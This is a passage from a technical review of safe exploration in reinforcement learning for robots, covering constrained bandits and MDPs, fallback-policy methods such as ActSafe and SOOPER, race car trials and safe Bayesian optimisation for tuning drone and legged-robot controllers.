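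If the new action does cost 1, the robot can keep taking it in 11% of rounds forever. This is because the limit applies to expected cost, which averages the harmful action with the safe one the robot might have picked instead. In 900 rounds, the robot could take the harmful action about 100 times, for a step-wise violation of 80. If a cost of 1 means a collision, it could collide about 100 times without breaking the limit on expected cost. Under a limit on each action taken, the robot could not try the new action until it had other evidence that the action was safe.

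### What a known safe action buys

A bandit is a problem without states, where each round is independent of what the robot did before. For a bandit with A actions, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret grows at most as √(AT)/m, where m is the margin between the limit and the known action's cost. The example's margin of 0.1 makes this bound ten times as large as a margin of 1 would.

The margin matters because the robot often can't certify the best safe policy yet, only a mixture of that policy and the known action, and the mixture earns less. To avoid overlooking the best policy, the algorithm has to be more optimistic about rewards, so it makes its confidence margins for reward 1 + 2/m times as wide as those for safety cost (21 times in the example). As a result, the robot spends longer testing actions that turn out to earn little.

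Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the larger of √(AT) and 1/m². For two actions, a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is about 1,400 and the upper bound about 14,000. These bounds leave open whether a narrow margin causes a fixed loss at the start or slows learning throughout. Kitamura and colleagues note that the regret bounds of all the existing safe algorithms they compare have the factor 1/m in front of the square root, and that nobody knows whether it can be removed.

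In a linear bandit, a list of numbers called features describes each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. Trying one action therefore gives information about others. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires that, with high probability, every action taken is safe. Its algorithm starts with random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the weights are, then enlarges the region as its estimates improve.

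The regret bound grows as √T if the best action lies inside the safety limit by a known margin, and as T^(2/3) if it lies exactly on the limit. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The bound is worse at the limit because some uncertainty always remains, so the robot can never certify that the best action is safe. This is a problem for robots because the reward often rises right up to the limit, as when a vehicle gets more reward for driving faster.

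*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) extends the approach to MDPs in which rewards, safety costs and transition probabilities are all linear in the same known features. The robot has to learn all three, but it starts out knowing one safe action in every state and that action's safety cost. With high probability it never takes an unsafe action, and its regret grows as √T, nearly matching that of algorithms that ignore safety.

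*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found an error in the regret proof. The proof assumed that a small change in the robot's estimates causes only a small change in the value of its best allowed action. This holds when the set of allowed actions is fixed, but here the set depends on the estimates. Suppose a car approaching a junction can choose an acceleration between 0 and 0.33 or between 0.67 and 1, because anything in between would put it in the path of another car. If the estimated safety limit drops from 0.67 to 0.66, the best allowed acceleration falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

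The bound still holds, with an extra factor of √ln(1/d), if the robot can always scale an action back gradually to the known safe one. This factor is about 2 for a limit of d = 0.01. For action sets with gaps, Roknilamouki and colleagues add a first phase in which the robot takes random actions close to the known safe one until its estimated safe set is stable. In a simulated merging task with 2,000 episodes of this phase, the average regret per episode fell over time and the car never broke the lane-keeping rule. A separate module prevented collisions, so the experiment did not test whether the car could learn to avoid them.

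A limit on an episode's expected total cost applies to a whole policy, so the robot needs a fallback policy instead of a single safe action. Early in training, its estimates may be too uncertain to certify any policy, even the fallback. Kitamura and colleagues have the robot run the fallback whenever its uncertainty about that policy exceeds half the safety margin. For the bandit version, they prove that the number of such runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The robot therefore uses the fallback in a shrinking share of rounds, although a small margin can require many runs.

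### Learning without a known safe action

Xiong and colleagues drop the assumption of a known safe action. Their algorithm treats every state as safe until measurements show otherwise. Like the shield calculation, it works backwards from the unsafe states it has found, so the robot avoids states from which it cannot continue safely.

For S states, the step-wise violation grows as √(ST), plus a fixed amount. Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low regret in every such problem must have a violation of at least this order in some of them. If a safe action is known in advance for every state, the violation drops from √(ST) to zero, with high probability.

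The fixed amount is S²AH² for episodes of H steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, it comes to 100 million. Since a single step can add at most 1, the bound allows each of the first 100 million steps to be as bad as possible. The algorithm did far better in simulation, where its reward converged to that of the best safe policy. The bound helps describe growth over very long training, but it is little help in predicting how many times a particular robot will crash.

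Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, give bounds that depend on how hard the particular problem is. A safe policy must exist, but the robot doesn't need to know it. Over K episodes, regret grows at most as

√(SAHKv) + S√(AH³ · min(K, C)) + S²AH²

Here v is the largest variance in return among safe policies. A sharper version replaces v with the variance the robot encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode, if that is smaller. C measures how hard it is to identify unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 adds 1/0.1² = 100 to C, and one that exceeds it by 0.01 adds 10,000. An action within the limit is also unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe actions. If it leads there 1% of the time, and the only action there exceeds the limit by 0.1, it adds 100/0.01 = 10,000.

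Safety rules can make the reward easier to learn if they exclude routes with random outcomes, because the remaining policies have less variance and the robot needs fewer measurements to compare them. When v is zero, regret on a fixed problem grows only with powers of the logarithm of K. But the robot may need many trials to discover a rare route to disaster, even if that route adds almost nothing to the variance.

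Zuo and colleagues prove that regret must depend on both v and C. But for the term with C, their upper bound is H√S times their lower bound, a factor of 500 for the robot with 100 states and 50 steps. Exactly how much regret is needed to identify unsafe actions is still unknown.

In the table, n is the number of features and m the safety margin. "None" means no violations with high probability.

| Result | Known beforehand | Limit applies to | Regret | Violations |
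|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, 2019 | Small region of safe actions | Each action | √T or T^(2/3) | None |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | One safe action | Expected cost per round | n√T/m | None |
| Amani and colleagues, 2021 | Safe action in every state | Each action | √(n³H³T), times a safety factor | None |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Fallback policy | Expected total per episode | √(n⁵H⁸K)/m | None |
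| Xiong and colleagues | No safe action | Each step | √(H³SAT) | √(ST) + S²AH² |
| Zuo and colleagues | No safe action | Each step | Formula above | H√(SAK) + S²AH² |

### Exploring before there is a reward

In reward-free exploration, the robot first learns how its environment works, without receiving any reward. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the robot has to compute a good policy without further trials. The method suits a robot whose users haven't decided what they want, or will want several different things. It is demanding because the robot has to collect enough data for every reward function it might later receive.

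*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit on the expected safety cost of every exploration episode. The robot knows the safety costs and a fallback policy, but not the transition probabilities. It runs the fallback policy until it has enough data on it. From then on, among the policies whose estimated safety cost plus uncertainty is within the limit, it runs the one it is most uncertain about. It stops exploring when its uncertainty about that policy is small.

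The robot may later need a policy that it could not safely run during exploration. Huang and colleagues show that it will still know enough about such a policy. If the policy's uncertainty were still large, the robot could run it in a small share of episodes and the fallback in the rest, while staying within the limit. This mixture would have at least that share of the policy's uncertainty, so the robot would not have stopped exploring.

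This argument works only because the limit applies to an average. The robot may occasionally run a harmful policy if it usually does something safe, as in the example with the 11% share. A rule that forbids every unsafe step would also forbid this mixture.

For a robot with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the best comparable bound without safety is HS²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. With total reward scaled to at most 1 and ε = 0.1, this is already 200 million episodes. Safety leaves the growth with S, A, H and ε unchanged, which is what "nearly no additional" in the title refers to. But the bound also contains safety margins:

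(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

Δ is the gap between the safety limit and the lowest achievable safety cost, and κ is the known margin of the fallback policy. With Δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 50 times as large as without safety constraints. If the final policy must also meet a new safety limit with a gap of 0.2, the bound is 650 times as large. These are upper bounds, so the real increase may be smaller, but an engineer with a narrow safety margin should not expect it to be negligible.

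Xiong and colleagues also have a reward-free version, which needs neither a fallback policy nor known safety costs. Compared with an earlier method that ignores safety, it adds S²AH²/ε to a main term of H⁴SA/ε², leaving out a factor common to both. For the same 100 states and 50 steps, with ε set to 1% of the largest possible return, the increase is only 2%. But it saves trials by letting the robot exceed the safety limit while it explores, by up to the amount in the table. The final policy may also have an expected violation of up to ε per episode. Huang and colleagues' method avoids violations but assumes more knowledge at the start.

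### Traps

All these bounds assume that the robot can try again after a mistake. In a bandit, one round has no effect on the next, and in the MDP results each episode starts afresh, so a robot can lose at most one episode through a mistake. In practice, a mistake such as driving off a pier may leave the robot unable to start another episode.

Suppose a robot finds two identical levers. One opens a room where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other drops it into a shaft where it never earns anything. If the robot never pulls a lever, it misses out on a total reward of T over T steps. If it pulls one, it falls into the shaft with probability at least one half in at least one of the two possible arrangements. Any algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least T/2 in that arrangement.

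In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) prove a much more general result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent can't stop exploring, because an untested course of action might always turn out to be better. They show that it ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability one, assuming, roughly, that it never secures the maximum reward forever in the true environment.

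Reducing the rate of exploration over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one untested action is a trap, and from step 2 onwards the robot tries it with probability 1/t at step t. The robot survives the first T steps with probability 1/T, or 0.1% for a thousand steps. If it tries the action with probability 1/t² instead, it has a 50% chance of never trying it, and so of surviving forever. But the robot is equally likely to never try the action if it is in fact the best one.

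These results don't contradict the proofs for SafeMDP and similar algorithms, which cover only what the robot can safely reach and assume prior knowledge about safety. A robot without this knowledge has to get it from another source.

### Asking for help

A person who already knows the dangers can supply the missing knowledge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor take control. The mentor takes over less often as the agent expects to learn less from watching, and over time the agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The agent avoids reckless experiments, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best possible policy.

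*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies how often such a learner has to ask for help. In each round, the learner's action has some chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize its chance of getting through all the rounds without one. It can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations.

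In general, the learner has to ask the mentor for help in a fixed share of all rounds, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in an ordinary problem, where catastrophes can't happen, the share of rounds in which it asks and the added risk both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

A simple case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a robot must decide whether a shelf can hold each of a series of loads. The shelf has a fixed weight limit, which only the mentor knows. The robot accepts any load lighter than one the mentor has approved and rejects any load heavier than one the mentor has refused. It asks about the rest. If the weights are random and evenly spread, the expected number of questions in T rounds is at most

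2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

This is fewer than 15 questions for 1,000 loads and fewer than 29 for a million, and the robot never overloads the shelf. But if every new load falls between the heaviest approved weight and the lightest refused one, the robot has to ask every time.

Real decisions usually depend on more than one number. A robot comparing weight, shape, grip and surface will find fewer past cases close enough to rely on, so it will ask more questions before it can act alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the approach to MDPs with irreversible moves, where the number of questions and the regret also grow more slowly than the number of steps. The mentor still has to recognise the danger and answer before the robot acts, which may be realistic for a shelf-stacking robot but not for a car about to skid.

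## Simulation and robot trials of learning with a safe fallback policy

A car about to skid can't wait for a mentor's answer, but it can immediately switch to a cautious policy it already has. Three related methods, from overlapping teams centred on ETH Zurich, rely on this kind of prior knowledge. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of safe policies and gradually enlarges it. SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) keeps one cautious policy as a fallback that can take over at any step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests each new policy in several sampled models of the robot and accepts it only if it is safe in all of them.

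All three methods limit the expected total safety cost of a run, as in a constrained MDP, so a single run can still exceed the limit.

### Learning the dynamics

The methods assume that the robot's next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + random noise

where f is unknown. From the transitions recorded so far, the robot computes a prediction μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a). A function counts as plausible if it stays within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. If f is smooth and the engineer knows a bound on its norm, the true f remains plausible throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ.

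A Gaussian process can supply μ and σ for small problems, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For larger problems, all three methods train several neural networks on the same data and use their disagreement as σ. The true dynamics may lie outside that spread, so although the neural-network versions follow the theory, its proofs don't apply to them.

### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

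ActSafe judges a policy by its worst case. P(π) is the highest expected safety cost of policy π under any plausible f. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here D is an upper bound on how much higher the safety cost of π can be than that of π′, given how differently the two policies act. This is SafeOpt's expansion step applied to whole policies.

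In its first stage, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_c(πₙ, f) ≤ d in every episode n

where J_c is the expected total safety cost. After enough episodes, the final policy's return is also within ε of the best policy that repeated expansion could reach. The required number of episodes grows at least as T⁶/ε² for runs of T steps, so doubling the length of a run multiplies it by at least 64.

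One can't list all safe policies for a robot with continuous states and actions. The practical version therefore adds λσ to the predicted safety cost of each step, which makes uncertain steps look more dangerous. The engineer chooses λ.

As and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version of ActSafe on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten exploration episodes. An exploration method without safety rules and a version of ActSafe that used only the average prediction both exceeded the safety limits, but they reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

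In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, ActSafe learned from camera images. It exceeded the limits much less often than three competing methods, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. When the reward appeared only near the goal, ActSafe did far better than a learner that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the limit once across three tasks.

The safety limit sometimes helped exploration. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after a million exploration steps. Exploration without the limit needed 1.25 million because it also covered regions with nothing to gain. The ActSafe paper reports no trials on a physical robot.

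### SOOPER: when to hand over

SOOPER doesn't restrict the learner to policies that are safe from start to finish. Before each step, the learner proposes an action a, and the robot takes it only if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

C is the discounted safety cost of the episode so far. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the safety cost of taking action a now and following the fallback policy from then on. If their sum reaches d, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

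Suppose the limit is 10, the run has already used 6 of it, and discounting is negligible. A forecast of 3.5 for the proposed action brings the total to 9.5, so the learner may act, but a forecast of 4.2 brings it to 10.2, so the fallback takes over.

The rule works because each check accounts for switching to the fallback after the action. If an action passes, the robot can take it and then switch to the fallback while staying within the limit in expectation. If the next action fails, the robot uses the fallback instead, which the previous check already covered. At the first step, the fallback is within the limit by assumption.

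The forecast accounts for uncertainty by adding λσ to the safety cost of every predicted step. A forecast of 4.2, for example, might consist of 2.7 in predicted cost and 1.5 for uncertainty. Once more data have reduced the uncertainty term to 0.8, the forecast for the same action falls to 3.5 and the action passes.

The proof requires a very large λ:

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / σ_noise

Here n is the number of state variables and C̄ is the larger of the maximum safety cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With n = 7, γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 7.2 to the forecast, which is most of a limit of 10. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting in their experiments. On the cart-pole, higher values kept the robot within the limit more consistently but reduced the reward it earned.

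### Why imagined runs end at the handover

SOOPER trains the learner mostly on imagined runs in the learned model. An imagined run ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback policy, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from that point.

Suppose a shortcut would earn a reward of 12 if the robot could finish it, but the rule calls the fallback halfway. The robot has earned 3 by then, and the fallback earns another 4, for a total of 7. A longer route earns 9 and never triggers the rule. If imagined runs ignored the handover, the learner would value the shortcut at 12 and keep choosing it, and the real robot would earn 7 every time. With the handover included, the learner values the shortcut at 7, so it learns to avoid the fallback because the longer route earns more.

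The reward at the end also matters. If the learner received no reward after a handover, it would value the shortcut at 3 and choose a third route worth 5, even though starting the shortcut and then handing over earns 7.

Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. On the cart-pole and a simulated race car, the learner had higher safety costs without them. With the early endings, the robot called the fallback policy less often as training went on.

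The learner also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER needs no separate exploration stage. This allows a bound on regret over all N episodes, in addition to the safety limit in each:

R(N) ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) · √N, and J_c(πₙ, f) ≤ d for every n

Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Γ is the most information that the measurements can provide about the dynamics. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows slowly, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But the regret bound contains Γ to the power of 7/2, so if Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound grows in proportion to N and no longer shows that the robot improves.

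### Safe in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues replace the added uncertainty cost with a set of M sampled models, f₁ to f_M. Each is a complete guess at the dynamics, clipped to the plausible range as data arrive. In each episode, the robot runs the policy with the highest predicted return that satisfies

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

The margin Δ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample.

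For example, with d = 10 and Δ = 1, suppose five models predict safety costs of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 for a policy. The average of 8.4 looks safe, but the robot rejects the policy because one plausible model predicts 12. If further driving shows that this model was wrong, clipping changes its prediction, and the robot may then be able to use the policy.

The second difference is that Vignola and colleagues make the robot explore by requiring the total uncertainty along its predicted run to reach a threshold. With a bonus, an engineer has to decide how much reward a given amount of information is worth. Suppose the threshold is 2, and the policy with the highest reward has a predicted return of 50 and an uncertainty of 2.5. The robot runs this policy because it will learn enough from it. Once the policy's uncertainty falls to 1.5, the robot has to switch to another policy, with a return of 46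 and an uncertainty of 2.1. A bonus would cause the same switch only if each unit of uncertainty were worth more than 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7 units of reward.

When no safe policy reaches the threshold, the robot stops exploring and runs the safe policy with the highest predicted return. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, J_c(πₙ, f) ≤ d holds in every episode, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and

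J_r(best reachable policy) − J_r(final policy) ≤ ε

where J_r is the expected return. "Reachable" means that a continuous path of safe policies, each with some margin, connects the policy to one that was safe at the start.

The safety proof needs at least one sample that is close to the true dynamics everywhere. The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

B bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the initial prediction, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05 and B = φ = 1, a cart-pole with four state variables needs about 1,200 samples, and a car with seven needs about 109,000. Setting φ = 1 is optimistic, because the closest sample of the cart-pole must be within about 0.000006 of the true dynamics for runs of 200 steps, noise of 0.1, safety costs of up to 1 per step and a starting policy 5 units below the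 limit.

The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can call for many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their main Gaussian-process tests also drew a new random prediction at each step, a faster procedure that the proof doesn't cover. These tests therefore show that the idea works on the chosen tasks, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions are realistic.

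### Simulated comparisons

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. They used five tasks and repeated each five times. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a fallback policy, and with two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs that don't guarantee safety during learning.

SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did the same. It also stayed within the limit on a cart-pole seen only through small greyscale images. These results are averages over 128 runs of each policy. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate expected cost, but it can hide individual bad runs.

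In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made the goal harder to find. SOOPER's fallback was a policy trained on the larger goal, while SAILR's fallback was to brake. Both kept the robot safe, but SAILR learned more slowly, even though both learners started from the same trained policy. Learners that started from scratch failed to reach good performance in 200 episodes with either fallback. Part of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from starting with a policy that already leads roughly to the reward.

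On the pendulum and the cart-pole, Vignola and colleagues compared their sampling method with ActSafe and with a version of their method that checked safety only under the average prediction. Their method stayed within the safety limit in every episode, while the average-only version exceeded it in both tasks. On the pendulum, their method also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

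They then compared the neural-network version with SOOPER on five larger tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models on recorded data and ran the learning five times from each, for 25 runs per task. The sampling method stayed within the limits and earned higher rewards than the safe alternatives. A similar learner without extra caution exceeded the limits in some tasks. However, SOOPER's fallback came from the sampling method's preliminary training, so the comparison doesn't show how SOOPER would do with a fallback prepared by its usual procedure.

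### The race car trials

Both SOOPER and the sampling method have learned on a physical robot, a small remote-controlled race car. The car must reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. A controller sets the steering and throttle 60 times a second, and a motion-capture system tracks the car. Measurements and commands arrive with delays, so Vignola and colleagues give the learner several recent measurements and commands at once, 45 numbers in total.

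| Trial | Starting point | Repetitions | Comparison | Average safety cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Policy from a simulator | 5 | Starting policy | Within limit | About twice the starting policy's |
| SOOPER | Policy from 25,000 recorded steps | 5 | Starting policy | Within limit | Near the best achievable |
| Sampling method | Model and policy from 25,000 recorded steps | 3, of 75 episodes each | Same method, average prediction only | Within limit; comparison method's was higher | Above the starting policy's |

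These trials are valuable because the car improved within a practical number of episodes, with real delays and tyre friction. The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the safety limit. The safety cost of a collision is the kinetic energy lost in it, and Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 to allow light contact.

The reported costs are also averages over repetitions, so a hard collision in one repetition might not be visible in them. The theorems allow such a collision, but that would not be good enough if the obstacle were a person.

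All three trials used the same type of car and nearly the same task, and none compared SOOPER directly with the sampling method. The trials are weak evidence about robots that carry loads, touch objects or work near people.

### How unknown is the reward?

ActSafe's theory assumes that the reward and safety cost functions are known and only the dynamics are unknown. In the pendulum and cart-pole tests, the planner had the reward formula. The theorems for SOOPER and the sampling method also assume both functions are known, but in the neural-network experiments with these two methods, the robot learned to predict reward and safety cost from observed values.

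The learner had to discover those values, but they still came from formulas that engineers had written to define good performance. In the race car task, Wendl and colleagues reward progress towards the goal, add a bonus for being within 0.3 of it, and subtract penalties for large or abrupt control commands.

Wendl and colleagues outline an extension of their proof to unknown rewards. It assumes that the reward and safety cost are smooth functions and that the robot can measure both. The planner uses the upper end of the confidence interval for each, which makes it optimistic about reward and cautious about safety, like the Gaussian-process methods described earlier. The regret bound keeps the same form.

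ActSafe and the sampling method would need a similar change to their exploration, because both measure only uncertainty about movement. Suppose a delivery robot can use either of two identical corridors, and people in one of them dislike being disturbed. After a few trips, the robot can predict its movement in both corridors perfectly. ActSafe's first stage would then give the robot no reason to visit either, and the sampling method might stop exploring before the robot learns which corridor people prefer. Adding uncertainty about the reward to σ would fix this if each trip produces a measurement.

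SOOPER's switching rule doesn't use the reward, so it separates safety from reward as shields do. Unlike with shields, this separation depends on the learned dynamics being accurate enough. All three methods assume a reward for each step, but a person watching a robot may give only one score for a whole run.

### Where does the safe starting policy come from?

The methods have slightly different starting requirements. ActSafe needs at least one policy that meets the limit under the true dynamics. SOOPER's fallback must meet the limit under every model that the initial knowledge allows. The sampling method needs some policy that meets the limit with a margin under all such models, so the engineer must know how wrong the initial model could be.

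The experiments didn't always start with such a policy. In its camera tasks, ActSafe first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was 4% of the training, but still 200 episodes of 1,000 steps. As and colleagues compare it to a supervised period in a controlled setting, which may be realistic for a robot in a padded test area. They also trained in a simulator first and then changed the physics. Without the extra caution and a cautious optimiser, the robot didn't always stay safe after the change.

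For the race car, the recorded data came from driving with an existing policy that Vignola and colleagues describe as safe but suboptimal. Data collection was safe because a trusted policy already existed, and the method's contribution was to improve on it.

Wendl and colleagues tested how much the fallback's quality matters. In a navigation task, SOOPER safely reached the best performance from each of three fallbacks that differed in caution. It also stayed safe when random disturbances changed each control command by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallbacks had trained without them. All of these fallbacks were cautious enough to meet the safety limit, so the tests show that a safe fallback needn't be a good one, but not what happens when the fallback is unsafe.

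The switching rule offers little protection in that case. Suppose a simulator predicts that the fallback will cost 8 per run, its true cost is 12, and the limit is 10. At first, the forecasts are too low and the robot hands over too late. As the robot collects data, it corrects the forecasts, and nearly every first action then fails the check. The robot therefore hands over to the fallback immediately and breaks the limit in every episode, even though it follows the rule exactly. It would need another rule that stops it and calls a person.

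An engineer could test the fallback on the robot beforehand, but this takes many runs if failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the fallback crashes in fewer than 1% of runs requires about 300 independent runs without a crash, four times the 75 episodes in which the car learned with the sampling method.

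## The record of safe controller tuning on hardware

The race car learned a whole driving policy, but most learning on physical machines only tunes a few numbers in a controller that already works, such as how strongly a drone corrects an error in its position. Each trial runs the machine with one setting of these numbers and yields one measurement of performance, which serves as the reward. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next setting. Safe Bayesian optimisation, for which SafeOpt is the standard algorithm, tries only settings in the safe set.

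In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on hardware. They searched titles and abstracts in ten leading robotics venues, ten leading control venues and two large control conferences, then added papers from elsewhere without trying to be exhaustive. They included only studies that ran every trial on a physical machine and appeared by the end of 2025.

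Of the 110 studies, 57 used the plain method, with no special treatment of safety. Another 16 used safe exploration, which requires every trial to be safe. Ten had limits that only the final setting had to meet, and five used methods designed for crashes. Three studies belong to both of the last two groups, so 28 studies, about a quarter of the total, used at least one of these three safety methods.

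The 57 plain studies weren't necessarily dangerous, because many machines can run a bad setting without harm, and engineers often choose a search range that leaves out the worst settings. At least three of the 57 dealt with failed trials informally, by assigning a penalty or by using the data recorded before the failure. The review may still make tuning look safer than it is, because a tuning run that wrecks the robot is less likely to lead to a paper.

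The great majority of the studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. The original SafeOpt has to check a list of possible settings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings and five give 10 billion.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a robot. Their quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre and settle there within five seconds. They tuned two gains, one for the response to position error and one for the response to velocity. The reward subtracted penalties for position error, movement, tilt and control effort. They couldn't calculate the best gains because the manufacturer's onboard controller was proprietary and they had no accurate model of it.

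A setting counted as safe if it didn't perform much worse than the initial one. The reasoning was that an unstable drone scores far lower than a stable one over a long enough flight. The initial gains, both −0.4, were stable but performed poorly. The search range deliberately included positive gains of up to 0.1, which would certainly cause a crash.

SafeOpt began with three settings close to the initial one, then tried settings farther away to enlarge the safe set, and finally searched a finer grid around the best settings. None of the 30 trials fell below the safety threshold, and the drone ended up with a smooth, fast response. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with 0.1 for both gains, where the model was most uncertain, and that this would have made the drone unstable.

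The same three researchers ran further trials in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). They used the same one-metre task with a different controller, whose two numbers set how quickly the drone reacts and how strongly it damps its movement. They again defined safety by performance, but now measured performance by tracking error alone. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which reduce tracking error but also amplify sensor noise. The drone crashed badly, and they stopped the run.

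A second safety function then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second). With this function added, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before any trial broke a limit. More damping let the drone react slightly faster without rotating too quickly.

In a third task, the drone flew a circle of 1 metre radius at 1 metre per second. Every trial met both the limit on angular velocity and a limit of 0.2 metres on average tracking error. The researchers then added speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so that flights at one speed also provided information about slightly higher speeds. They could then safely raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the drone could no longer meet the tracking limit.

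The crash happened because tracking error was a poor measure of danger, and a better statistical model of tracking error wouldn't have solved this problem. Someone had to recognise that fast rotation was a warning sign and add a limit on it, which they did after the crash.

The successful runs show that the method can tune a real drone in a few dozen flights. They can't establish a failure rate, because the safety guarantee covers a whole run, so a safe run of 30 trials counts as only one test. A method that fails in one run out of five would still pass that test 80% of the time.

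### Walking robots

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the control gains of a legged robot. The controller relies on a simplified model of the robot, so gains that work in theory may work badly on the real machine. Different gaits also need different gains, so they gave the Gaussian process the gait as an extra input, much as the quadrotor study did with speed. They report safe tuning for several gaits, in simulation and on hardware, and better performance than with the alternatives.

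A safe initial setting may be harder to find for a robot that can fall over than for a drone that already hovers. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2022) tunes the walking controller of a two-legged robot, starting in a detailed simulation. The early failures then happen in simulation rather than on the hardware, but how well this protects the robot depends on how closely the simulation matches the real machine.

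### How wide should the confidence band be?

The width of SafeOpt's confidence intervals determines how cautious the algorithm is. In the proofs, an interval must extend at least this many standard deviations on each side of the prediction:

width = B + (R/σ) · √( 2 ln(D/δ) )

B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, R describes the true measurement noise, σ is the noise level assumed in the model, and δ is the allowed probability of error. D starts at 1 and grows as measurements accumulate. If the norm is 10, the width must exceed 10.

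Berkenkamp and colleagues used a width of 2. Stenger and colleagues found that most applications set the width to a constant by rule of thumb, usually 2 or 3. They judge that doing so often invalidates the guarantee but may still make the algorithm usefully cautious.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* acknowledges that a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If the model is right, a setting that barely passes at a width of 2 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Over thirty independent trials of such settings, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be 50%, compared with 4% at a width of 3. Most trials are further from the threshold, so the actual risk is lower, provided the model is right.

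Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when the confidence band is too narrow. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and fitted Gaussian processes to 10,000 noisy datasets from each. At a width of 2, the true function left the band somewhere for 27% of the datasets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions.

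A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The table compares the fixed width with the formula above under three assumed values of the norm. Final performance is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's true maximum that a run covers.

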